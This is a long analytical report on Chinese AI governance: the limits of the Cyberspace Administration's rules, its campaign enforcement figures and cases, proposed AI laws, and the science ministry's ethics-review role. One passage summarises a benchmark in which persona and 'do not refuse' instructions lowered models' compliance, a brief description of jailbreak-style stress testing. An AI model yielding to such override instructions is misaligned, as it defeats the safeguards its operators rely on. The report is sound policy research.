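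Even the higher fines are small for a large technology company. Only the Personal Information Protection Law ties its maximum fine to turnover, which is how a fine could reach the size of DiDi's, but that law does not address dangers unrelated to personal data. A suspension would hurt a large company much more than a fine. Roeingh reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in 2026. If it were offline for a few weeks, it could lose many of them to rivals.

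The CAC can act quickly against an AI app through app stores. The deep synthesis provisions require stores to check a service's security assessment and filing, and to refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. The companion measures give stores similar duties, and the labelling measures require them to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI. These checks save the CAC a good deal of work because they may stop an unfiled chatbot before it reaches the public. They don't help with models that companies access over a private connection, or models whose files anyone can download and run.

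Under a separate article of the generative AI measures, the CAC can have other agencies block a service from abroad that breaks Chinese law. Criminal punishment is a matter for the police, prosecutors and courts. For example, Chambers mentions that prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, over AI-generated pornography.

### Training runs, research and internal use

Article 2 limits the generative AI measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public are exempt. A developer can therefore train and study a frontier model, use it internally and sell access to customers abroad without filing anything under these measures. It is less clear whether the measures cover services sold to businesses in China, because the text does not define "the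 public".

Publishing a model's weights, the numerical settings that allow others to run it, also falls largely outside the rules. A group of Chinese experts argued in the journal *Science* in 2025 that China had created a favourable setting for innovation by regulating service providers while exempting research and open-source release, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The group included lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, so its members knew the rules well and some had an interest in them. They still wanted more caution with frontier models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse. China has since introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI concluded in October 2026 that these would not end the release of open weights.

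The CAC still has some authority over training despite the exemption. Article 7 of the generative AI measures requires anyone who provides a service to the public to train with lawfully obtained data and base models, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and work to improve the quality of their data. A State Council regulation on network data, in force since January 2025, also requires companies that provide generative AI services to keep training data secure. Together with Article 19, these provisions let officials ask about a training run once the model has become a product.

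The CAC's rules in force in December 2026 do not require developers to announce a training run in advance, and they do not expressly allow the CAC to inspect or stop a run in progress. They also contain no compute threshold, an amount of computing power used in training above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce the risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that such thresholds may miss models whose abilities come from longer reasoning at the time of use and not from a larger initial training run. That is a good reason to design a threshold carefully, but China's lack of one still matters because the CAC has no other legal test that would bring a powerful unreleased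 model to its attention.

The CAC could try to use data law to intervene in a training run. The Data Security Law provides for a national security review of any data processing that may affect national security, and training a model involves processing a great deal of data. If the party leadership wanted to halt a run, the CAC and other agencies could plausibly use this review to justify it, and the DiDi case suggests they would act even if the law didn't fit perfectly. But the review is an exceptional measure and doesn't give the CAC information about which companies are training which models. Officials would need that information before they could halt a run.

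Ethics review comes closest to routine oversight of research, the stage that the CAC's rules miss. MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures for it on 2 April 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. However, an institution's own committee, or a service centre it hires, does the reviewing.

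### Authority over other agencies

China has no comprehensive AI law, although observers had expected one in 2024, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*. No statute gives the CAC the kind of coordinating role in AI that it has in cybersecurity. The generative AI measures list the CAC, the NDRC, MOST, MIIT, the police and several other departments, and require each to act within its existing duties. The CAC can lead the drafting of a joint rule, but it can't order MIIT to inspect a data centre or the NDRC to withhold computing power from a developer.

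The CAC's director, Zhuang, described a wider role for the agency in December 2026. Zhuang wrote that internet governance was extending from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents, and that it now covered the conduct of companies and users as well as content. This statement is a good guide to the agency's ambitions, but it gives the CAC no new legal powers.

The draft revision of the Measures for Internet Information Services, which the CAC published in July 2026, keeps the old division of labour. Article 4 would give the CAC general coordination of cybersecurity and the enforcement of content rules. MIIT, the telecommunications authority, would keep control of market access, market order, network resources and network security in the industry. The police would handle cybercrime and public order online, and the state security agencies would deal with threats to national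 security. The draft was open for comment until 2 August. If it takes effect in this form, the CAC will have a firmer basis for controlling what chatbots produce but no general authority over the companies that build them.

Other agencies have also been writing AI policies. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, part of the NDRC, published draft guidance with twelve measures on data for AI, according to Xinhua. The draft covers property rights in data, the lawful use of data for training, and responsibility when data changes hands, and its stated aim is to help AI develop. The ministries of education and commerce and the National Health Commission have guidelines for AI in their own sectors. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites an official count of around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. In the same article Zheng Ning, a law professor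 at the Communication University of China, calls for clearer rules on what developers, operators and users are each responsible for.

The courts have also begun to fill gaps. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on disputes over AI, including face-swapping and voice cloning (Zou, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). The guidance helps people who have already suffered harm and can identify who caused it.

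Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. Zou, who teaches law at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees the article as putting into statute principles that had been scattered across lower-ranking rules. Concordia AI points out that it creates no new binding duties for developers and appears in a chapter on government support.

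Both readings are fair, but the article could matter more than its wording suggests. The CAC's departmental rules must be based on statutes, and the older statutes deal with networks and data, not AI as such. If the CAC wanted to write a rule on testing powerful models before release, it could now cite a law that calls for AI risk assessment. It is far more doubtful that such a general clause could support a ban on training.

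China has no single AI law. Instead, regulators write a narrow rule for each technology or use as problems appear, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. The approach can produce rules quickly. The companion measures were first drafted in December 2025 and took effect about seven months later, in July 2026. Two articles in state media in April 2026 defended the approach, arguing that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly. But each new rule tends to follow a visible problem with a product, so dangers that could arise before there is any product, during training or internal use, are unlikely to prompt a rule in time.

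### What the expert drafts would change

Several groups of Chinese scholars have written model AI laws, hoping to influence the legislature. They disagree about how much a law should settle, and their proposals would affect the CAC differently.

The boldest proposal came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which published its first version in August 2023 and has since revised it. That version proposed a national office to oversee AI and a "negative list" of high-risk areas in which companies would need a permit even for research and development. The permits would give the new office the control over training that the CAC lacks, and the CAC could end up with less influence over AI than it has now.

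Scholars linked to the China University of Political Science and Law published a rival draft in March 2024. It would place heavier duties on "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, number of parameters or scale of use. This would introduce something like a compute threshold into Chinese law, though regulators would still have to set the number.

The Nanjing University draft of April 2026 is 13 pages long, while the other two are about 30 pages each. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a brief basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. According to Concordia AI, the draft would ban some uses of AI, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and set separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. Because it gives developers duties, it could extend regulation to companies that offer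 no public service. It would also give rights to people affected by AI decisions and limit the state's own use of AI, while the CAC's rules do little of either.

However, the Nanjing draft leaves the details to lower-ranking instruments, including departmental rules, so the CAC and the ministries would still write most of the rules that companies follow, with a stronger legal basis. The CAC's way of thinking also persists in the draft's list of high-risk activities. The list includes systems capable of large-scale dissemination or "social mobilisation", but it doesn't specifically cover help in making biological weapons or loss of human control.

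The government has sent mixed signals about when a law might come. On 31 July 2026 Jiang Yi, a spokesman for the NDRC, said work on an AI law would speed up, IT Home reported. Notably, the announcement came from the NDRC, the planning commission, rather than the CAC. Yet Xinhua's account of the legislature's August session lists the bills one by one and includes none on AI. Its headline for the November session featured bills on public-interest litigation and water. A bill normally needs three readings at separate sessions, and the legislature's Standing Committee usually meets every two months, so even an AI bill first read in December 2026 would be unlikely to pass before the spring of 2027.

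## Does the Cyberspace Administration enforce its AI rules?

The CAC often enforces its AI rules, but mostly against harmful content, missing labels and skipped assessments. Its published AI cases mention no fines. It relies heavily on campaign-style enforcement, meaning short, intense national drives against chosen targets, instead of routine supervision. Platforms and app stores do much of the searching and deleting. The CAC publishes large removal totals but few details about the companies it punished, so outsiders can see that it is active but can't tell how many companies obey.

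### Who does the work

The central CAC chooses the targets and announces the results, while provincial and city offices usually deal with the companies. In April 2026, for example, the central CAC directed local offices to summon the operators of three ByteDance products over labelling failures, according to MLex's *China targets ByteDance apps, website over AI labeling breaches as oversight tightens* (2026).

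Provincial offices differ in how rigorously they assess AI services for the registries, according to Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), which reviewed the first ten months of the labelling measures for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Local offices also use different methods during campaigns. In 2026 Beijing's office told platforms to upgrade their review systems to catch new variants of banned material. Shanghai's office pushed platforms to audit themselves and published material explaining the risks of AI, as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports. Without published staffing or budget figures, outsiders cannot tell how many inspectors either approach requires or what it costs.

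The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, run a series of campaigns called Jingwang ("cleaning the web") alongside the CAC's own series, Qinglang ("clean and bright"). According to Qian, the CAC concentrates on companies. It checks whether they have registered their services, assessed security and labelled their output, and it has unlabelled services removed from app stores. The police concentrate on people who use AI to spread fake news, and warn, summon or punish them.

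Qian could not establish how the CAC and the police coordinate or refer cases to each other, and their mandates overlap, according to research from the police ministry. One case that the CAC published in September 2026 does include a referral. An employee of a Beijing company had planted malicious code in an app with about 350,000 users. The local cyberspace office fined the company for failing to notice and referred the employee's suspected crime to the police.

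Other agencies play smaller roles in enforcement. The broadcasting regulator has acted against AI alterations of classic films and television, but it has also hosted competitions for AI-made content. MIIT co-signed the labelling measures, but Qian names only the CAC and the police as leading enforcers.

Companies do most of the daily work. Under the labelling measures, platforms must check users' posts for AI-generated material and add a visible label if the file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the user declares it, or the platform's own detection finds signs of it. During the 2026 campaign, Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and other platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, according to the CAC. The app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their checks on developers and rechecked apps they already carried.

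The CAC also takes tips from the public. In June 2026 it opened a special channel for complaints about AI, as GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a Special Reporting Area* describes.

This arrangement gives the CAC a reach its own staff could hardly match, but it also makes enforcement depend on each platform's interests. Xiaohongshu, a social network known in English as Rednote, has a commercial reason to be strict, because automated accounts damage the sense of human contact its users come for. Qian reports that the company handled over one million instances of AI-related misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI. A platform that earns money from traffic may prefer to tolerate synthetic posts.

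### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC began a three-month national campaign against AI misuse in spring 2025. The first phase dealt with illegal AI applications and the identification of AI-generated content, and the second with people who used AI for impersonation, rumours or pornography (China Daily, 2025).

A four-month campaign followed on 30 April 2026. Its targets included disinformation, violations of minors' rights and distortions of classic works, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). It also targeted "digital swill", low-grade AI material with muddled logic or harmful values, and was to check whether large models had registered and had safety reviews in place. The police ministry and other agencies took part, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud,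 and disinformation*.

The table compares the 2026 totals with those for the first phase of the 2025 campaign. The 2025 totals come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

| Official total | 2025, first phase only (April to June) | 2026 (30 April to 2 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Items of content removed | Over 960,000 | Over 5.61 million |
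| Accounts acted against | Nearly 3,700 | Over 49,000 |
| AI products or services dealt with | Over 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents | Over 2,400 websites and apps |

Removals rose almost sixfold, and actions against accounts rose about thirteenfold. The 2026 period was roughly twice as long, but that explains only part of these increases. Actions against products fell, though the categories differ between the two years.

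The comparison is also skewed because the 2025 figures cover only the campaign's first phase, which concentrated on products and left most of the action against users for later, while the 2026 figures cover the whole campaign. A rise in deletions and a fall in products would therefore be likely even if the CAC had worked equally hard in both years. The CAC may well have done more in 2026, but these totals are weak evidence for it.

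Smaller drives took place between the two campaigns. In December 2025 the authorities announced a month-long drive against AI-altered videos of classic works, according to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on Harmful AI-Generated Video Content* (2025). In February 2026 the CAC reported penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a drive against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content*, 2026). Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, called this the first major enforcement action the CAC had disclosed since labelling became mandatory five months earlier.

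Another four-month campaign, on AI content that harms minors, began in July 2026, according to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026). It overlapped with the campaign already running, so if it ran its full length, China had at least one national AI campaign under way from the end of April to about November 2026. Attention was nearly continuous, though the target kept changing, so the usual picture of a short burst followed by months of neglect doesn't fit that year very well.

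### What the totals count

The figure of 5.61 million removals measures activity, but it can't show how well the rules are obeyed unless the CAC also reports how much illegal content people posted and how much of it stayed online, which it doesn't. A rise in removals could mean that enforcement improved, that violations increased, or that the CAC widened its definition of what to remove.

According to Qian, users upload more than 130 million videos a day across the Chinese internet, and Xiaohongshu alone receives over nine million posts. The 2026 campaign removed an average of about 45,000 items a day, or roughly one for every 2,900 videos uploaded. Qian is probably right that the 960,000 removals in 2025 barely reduced the problem, but comparing removals with uploads cannot prove it, because most uploads are lawful and nobody knows how many uploads should have been removed.

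The local and national figures are also hard to reconcile. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that by mid-June 2025 Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents. The national totals for the same phase were 960,000 items and 3,500 products, so they depended heavily on one city. Shanghai's office may have supervised most of the removals because Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and the shopping company PDD are based there, or local offices may count differently.

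Account figures raise a similar difficulty. In May 2026 the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, put the number of accounts removed for unlabelled AI content at over 98,000. That is twice the total for all offences in the four-month campaign that had just begun, but the summary does not give the period its number covers. Xiaohongshu's figure of 800,000 AI-run accounts is much larger still, so the campaign total evidently excludes most of what platforms do on their own initiative.

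Beijing's office announced in September 2026 that 68 large technology companies in the city had adopted both visible and embedded labels. The companies had labelled 597 billion items when AI generated them and over 800 million more during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026). These figures are closer to a measure of compliance because they count content that met the rule, but they leave out unlabelled items and come from the office whose performance they reflect.

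### ByteDance, a mini-program and two relay sites

Individual cases show more clearly what happens to a company that breaks the rules. The table covers the April 2026 labelling sanctions and the two AI cases among the ten enforcement cases the CAC published on 15 September 2026.

| Service | Breach | Penalty | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, all from ByteDance | Failed to label AI-generated content effectively | Summons, order to correct, warning, and penalties for the individuals responsible | None mentioned |
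| WeChat mini-program of a Sichuan company | No visible labels or labels in metadata; no security assessment | Removal of the mini-program | None mentioned |
| Two websites of a Jiangsu company reselling access to large models | No security assessment | Order to correct and to deal strictly with the people responsible; warning | None mentioned |

The ByteDance case involved well-known products, including Jianying, the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut. Users of Maoxiang (Catbox) create virtual characters and talk to them, and Jimeng (Dreamina) generates content with AI, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). The CAC found that the three products had broken the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI and labelling measures, according to a translation of its statement in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt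 with websites and platforms* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the individuals responsible were also penalised.

The CAC publicly embarrassed one of China's most powerful technology companies by naming the products, which is evidence that it can act against large firms. But the known penalties were light, especially compared with DiDi's billion-dollar fine. The CAC also did not explain how serious the failures were, so it's impossible to tell whether a warning was proportionate or lenient.

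The Sichuan mini-program offered AI conversation and image generation inside WeChat. According to the CAC's notice of 15 September, its operator added no visible labels to the output and put no information about the content's origin in the files. Images users exported had no visible label either. The operator had also skipped the security assessment.

In *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, HexCode (2026), who writes about Chinese data law, takes the case to mean that a notice on the screen isn't enough and that labels must work in the file and survive a download. Removal was much harsher than the warning ByteDance received. The operator had broken more rules, which may explain the difference, but the CAC has not published its reasoning in either case.

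The Jiangsu company's two websites were what Chinese developers call "API relays". They used APIs, the connections through which one program uses another, to offer conversation and question-answering from several companies' models in one place. The company could break the rules without owning a model because it was itself providing a generative AI service to the public. HexCode adds that the case does not mean every product that calls someone else's model needs its own security assessment.

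The relay business could matter for oversight because a customer who reaches a model through a relay can avoid the provider's checks on who is using it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network of vendors that sell developers in China cheap access to leading American models that are restricted or unavailable there. The CAC has now treated at least one relay operator as responsible for its service, though its notice does not name the models behind the Jiangsu sites, which may all have been Chinese.

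Six of the ten cases in the notice ended in fines, all for failures in network security or the handling of personal data. The CAC did not disclose the amount of any fine, and it withheld the companies' names, calling one "a Sichuan technology company". The two AI cases may have ended without fines because the generative AI measures set no fines of their own.

Other Chinese regulators disclose more. In February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices competition and advertising, published five cases of unfair competition in AI. In one, it named Shanghai Entropy Cloud Network Technology and disclosed a fine of 62,692.70 yuan (roughly US$9,000) for the company's deceptive marketing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62’692.7 fine*. The fine is small, but publishing it lets competitors see the penalty.

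The CAC had published a similar set of ten cases in September 2025. One concerned a Zhejiang technology company and the safety assessment for deep synthesis, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* records. The police released their own cases at about the same time, according to MLex's *China flags sensitive personal data, AI violations in latest enforcement push* (2025).

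Leading AI developers have also faced scrutiny over personal data. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps that had collected more personal data than users had authorised or the service needed. The list included the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

### Checks from outside

Independent researchers have tested parts of the system, but no published study appears to measure how much AI content on Chinese platforms carries the required label. The best evidence comes from two informal checks. In February 2026, after the CAC's drive on labelling, a researcher from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, found many unlabelled AI-generated videos on Xiaohongshu. Qian again found many on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels in early June, about a month into the next campaign.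 Neither drew a systematic sample, so their observations show that unlabelled videos were easy to find but can't be used to estimate what share of AI-generated videos lacked labels.

Testing how platforms label AI content before and after a campaign would give a much better idea of whether campaigns work. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter at Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and recorded which ones were labelled. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, but they did so inconsistently. The same test could be run on Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu.

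Comparison with Western platforms shows that much of the problem is technical. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines labelling under European law, reports that audits have generally found labelling to be partial and uneven across platforms. China's rules are stricter, but its platforms face the same difficulties. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the metadata. Qian cites commercial detectors that identified 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real photographs that AI had partly altered.

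Platforms also mistake human work for AI output. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that platforms flag text they wrote themselves, and some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that a human made it. China has no binding standard for how accurate a platform's detection must be, only a vague practice guide. The CAC can therefore punish a platform for poor detection without having told it what accuracy is required.

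Studies of registration leave a similar gap. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares China's algorithm registry with a British register of algorithms used in government. It counts 5,822 Chinese entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. In China, registration is a condition of entering the market, while the British register only requires disclosure.

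The large number of entries suggests that many companies take the duty seriously. Some may also want subsidies, since Shenzhen pays up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm. Pi and colleagues did not assess whether the registry is effective, and the registry does not show how many services never registered. Some services, such as the Jiangsu relay sites, operate without the required checks.

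The strongest result for the CAC comes from a test of models' answers. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models questions in six categories and scored their answers against China's content rules. Chinese models complied 97% of the time and foreign models 89%. The gap was widest on the constitution and "socialist core values".

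A harder version of the test added an instruction to adopt a dangerous persona, and the Chinese models scored 99% and the foreign ones 75%. Adding an order not to refuse lowered the scores to 91% and 61%. The CAC's filing procedure tests for much the same content, and developers evidently train their models to pass. The benchmark cannot separate the effect of the CAC's enforcement from other influences, such as the developers' choice of training data. But it suggests that Chinese companies comply well when a rule is specific, the regulator tests for compliance before launch, and failure keeps the product off the market. The rules on labelling users' posts meet each of these conditions much less well.

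### "Selective and uneven"

The critic whose 2025 argument opened the discussion of Chinese regulators called their enforcement campaign-style and "selective and uneven". The critic credited this description to the 2025 edition of *State of AI Safety in China*, a report by Concordia AI, and applied it to both the CAC and MOST. It can be tested against the CAC's campaigns and cases since then. It is harder to apply to MOST, which does not run these campaigns and is not among the enforcers Qian identifies for the labelling rules.

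The CAC is selective about which subjects it pursues. Its campaigns have targeted false news, impersonation, vulgar material and harm to children. Its two AI cases of September 2026 also concerned what the notice called "content security risks". None of the published cases involved a model's ability to help with hacking or weapons, or the safety of a training run. The CAC promised to check large models' safety reviews in its 2026 campaign, but Xinhua's account of the results gives no separate figure for such checks. This selectivity follows from the rules, which were written for public services and their content, so the enforcers are not solely to blame.

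There is less evidence that the CAC favours some companies over others. It has named products from ByteDance, but it does not name the smaller firms whose penalties it publishes. If it protected powerful companies, one would expect the opposite. But the CAC chooses which cases to announce, so the public would not know if it had found the same labelling failures at another large company and settled them privately. The charge of favouritism is plausible, but these cases do not prove it.

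The evidence suggests that enforcement is uneven. Provinces assess services with different rigour, Shanghai accounted for most of the removals in one phase of a national campaign, and platforms police their users according to their own business interests. Practice varies even within ByteDance. Its short-video service Dramart explains the legal requirements to users who ask for output without a watermark, while Jimeng simply sells unmarked output as a benefit for paying customers. The rules permit unmarked output on certain conditions, so Jimeng's offer isn't necessarily illegal.

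Some unevenness would exist under any regulator. Western platforms label inconsistently too, and inspectors everywhere have to decide where to look first.

### Are campaigns a good way to enforce AI rules?

Campaigns suit a regulator with more services than it can inspect. China has about 2,200 filed or registered generative AI services and applications, besides the thousands of entries in the algorithm registry. Inspecting them all regularly would take many technically trained officials. In a campaign, the CAC can direct every provincial office, platform and app store to work on the same few problems for several months.

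The CAC can also change targets quickly. In 2026, it made AI-generated "digital swill" a national target without a new law. But the first major action on labels that it disclosed came five months after the labelling measures took effect. The delay may have been a deliberate grace period for companies still building labelling systems.

Qian defends repeated campaigns as a way for the CAC to keep violations within an acceptable range, rather than to achieve perfect compliance. Detection tools are too poor for perfect compliance, and insisting on it would push platforms to flag even more human work by mistake. In Qian's view, the CAC tolerates some violations, but companies and users hold back because they know another campaign will come.

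This is a reasonable way to control a nuisance such as unlabelled cat videos, where a few thousand failures do little harm, but a poor way to control a danger where a single failure could be catastrophic. Even for labels, the evidence that it deters violations is mixed, because unlabelled videos remained easy to find after successive campaigns.

Campaigns also reward the wrong kind of effort, because local offices and platforms can report millions of deleted posts, while a careful examination of one company's safety procedures would add almost nothing to the totals. Companies have reason to fix what the current campaign targets and put off the rest. Announcing the targets in advance makes campaigns more predictable, but companies still can't predict the penalty when the CAC withholds names, amounts and reasons.

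The CAC is capable of steadier supervision. In one of the September 2026 cases, a weak password on a Henan hospital's medical examination system had exposed patients' records. The local office ordered a full repair. When it checked again, it found that the licences for the hospital's firewall and other security tools had expired and that 700 vulnerabilities remained, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. It fined both the hospital and the managers directly responsible. The published AI cases don't mention any follow-up checks like this, so outsiders do not know whether ByteDance's labels improved after the warning.

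## What role does the Ministry of Science and Technology still have?

MOST has more influence over China's research priorities than it had before 2023, but less over the companies that build AI. It serves the party commission that directs science policy, plans publicly funded research, coordinates the national system of ethics review and helps decide which technologies may leave the country. It doesn't license AI products, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) now leads the ethics review of AI.

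### How MOST became an AI governance body

The State Council's national AI development plan, issued in July 2017, aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 and promised ethical norms, laws and a capacity for safety assessment along the way. MOST ran the office that coordinated 15 departments to carry it out. The ministry promoted AI companies before it wrote any principles for them, and one of its first steps was to choose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek to lead national platforms for self-driving cars, city management, medical imaging and speech.

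The ministry's governance work began in 2019, when it set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. In June of that year the committee published eight principles, including fairness, privacy, and safety and control. In September 2021 it issued more detailed ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. Under these norms, users should be able to stop an AI system at any time, and AI should always remain under human control. The norms carried no penalties, and no official was responsible for checking compliance. But they appeared before the CAC's first binding rules on algorithms took effect, so in those years MOST was the most visible Chinese institution writing about AI governance.

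MOST was meanwhile building a system of ethics review for all of science. Its 2021 draft, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, called for reviews of research that could endanger life, social stability, privacy or the environment. The party and the State Council issued the final version in 2022. In October 2023, lawyers at Han Kun described this and other ethics policies since 2019 as mostly general guidance that lacked practical rules.

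China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which have been in force since 1 December 2023. An organisation that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from other organisations. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a project before it begins.

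Seven kinds of research also need a second review by an outside panel of at least five experts. Four are in biology and medicine, such as basic research on changing the genes of human embryos. The other three involve AI:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness
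- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

Under the 2023 measures, MOST guides the whole ethics system, publishes the list of research that needs a second review, runs the national registration platform and interprets the measures. It does little of the supervision, and even when it led the ethics system it relied on others to find and punish violations. Other ministries and provincial departments oversee the organisations in their own fields and regions, and organisations investigate their own violations first. If an organisation itself comes under suspicion, the department above it investigates. If it has no such department, as would be the case for many private companies, its province's science department investigates.

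### The 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct science policy. In *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*, Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) explain that the commission absorbed several leading groups, including a State Council group that the premier had chaired. Unlike those groups, the commission makes policy and can issue documents in its own name. It sets research strategy, chooses major projects, allocates resources to national laboratories and promotes cooperation between civilian and military science. The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, an advisory body of experts, now reports to it.

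Naughton and colleagues compare the commission with earlier bodies that China set up when it felt threatened from abroad. The first, created in 1962 under Premier Zhou Enlai, brought 26 ministries together to build nuclear weapons and missiles. The new commission is a similar response to American technology sanctions, but it has many more technologies to master. This makes it an unlikely source of restraint on AI, although it could also use its power to mobilise every ministry to stop a project.

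In 2023 Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair the commission, but Ding Xuexiang got the post. Ding trained in materials science, according to MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024), and had served as Xi's chief of staff. MOST also remains a ministry under the State Council, where Ding is executive vice premier.

MOST lost many of its functions when it became the commission's office.

| Function that MOST lost | Who received it |
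|---|---|
| High-tech industry policy, high-tech zones and the technology market | MIIT |
| Technology for farming and rural development | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| Research planning for health, the environment and other social fields | NDRC, National Health Commission, environment ministry and others |
| Recruitment of foreign experts | Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security |
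| Control of human genetic resources, such as DNA samples | National Health Commission |
| Assessment and direct management of research projects | Specialised agencies, which MOST oversees |

The ministry kept basic research, national laboratories, major national projects, technology transfer, research integrity and international scientific cooperation. It also kept the job of checking how the specialised agencies run their projects. Chinese commentators described this division of roles as separating the athletes from the referees. The 2018 reorganisation had the same aim, and Naughton and colleagues interpret the second attempt in 2023 as an admission that the first failed.

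### Smaller, and closer to power

The case that the reorganisation demoted MOST is that project budgets moved to other agencies and MIIT took over the high-tech zones, where many technology companies are based. A ministry needs regular contact with AI developers to supervise them, and MIIT now has far more of it than MOST does.

MacroPolo, by contrast, describes the whole of MOST, rather than one department within it, as the commission's executive office. Officials elsewhere would therefore read anything MOST issues as the will of the Politburo Standing Committee. By December 2024 the commission had used MOST to make MIIT, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering adopt guidelines that recognised its authority over national research projects. The transport ministry was drafting similar rules so that its projects would remain eligible for central funds.

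These examples are good evidence that MOST gained influence over publicly funded research. They don't show that it gained any over AI companies, and later events suggest that it didn't. Two years later, MIIT, a ministry of the same rank, took the lead in AI ethics review, which would be hard to explain if other departments treated every MOST document as an order from the top. MOST's new authority seems to depend on the commission's interest in a subject, and the commission is mainly interested in breakthroughs. MacroPolo found that Ding spent much of 2024 touring companies, universities and laboratories to speed up the commercial use of research.

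The change also made MOST less independent. It could once have objected to a risky national project as one ministry among many, but it now works for the commission that chooses those projects. Ding is above it in both the party and the State Council. MOST can warn him privately, and its scientific staff may make its warnings persuasive, but it can't overrule him.

But MOST is easier to hold to account in law than the CAC. Its rules on administrative penalties, issued in March 2023, allow a company or researcher to request a hearing before MOST imposes a heavy penalty and to challenge the result through administrative review or in court. The ministry must normally decide a case within 90 days, though it can extend the deadline twice. It must also publish penalties that have some social impact. The most serious cases go to a meeting of the ministry's leaders, which may be a meeting of its party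 group. These procedures protect people from arbitrary punishment, but MOST is still subject to political instructions.

### The AI ethics measures of 2026

MOST and eight other bodies joined MIIT in issuing the AI ethics measures of April 2026. Unlike the CAC's generative AI rules, these measures cover research and development that never leads to a public product.

The Chinese text of the measures requires universities, hospitals, companies and other organisations to give their ethics committees staff, offices and money, and to protect the committees' independence. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, a draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped these words. However, the final version still refers back to the 2023 measures, which require a committee only for research in sensitive areas. The new measures apply only to work that may pose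 ethical risks to people, public order, health or the environment, although SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* describes a framework for all AI activities.

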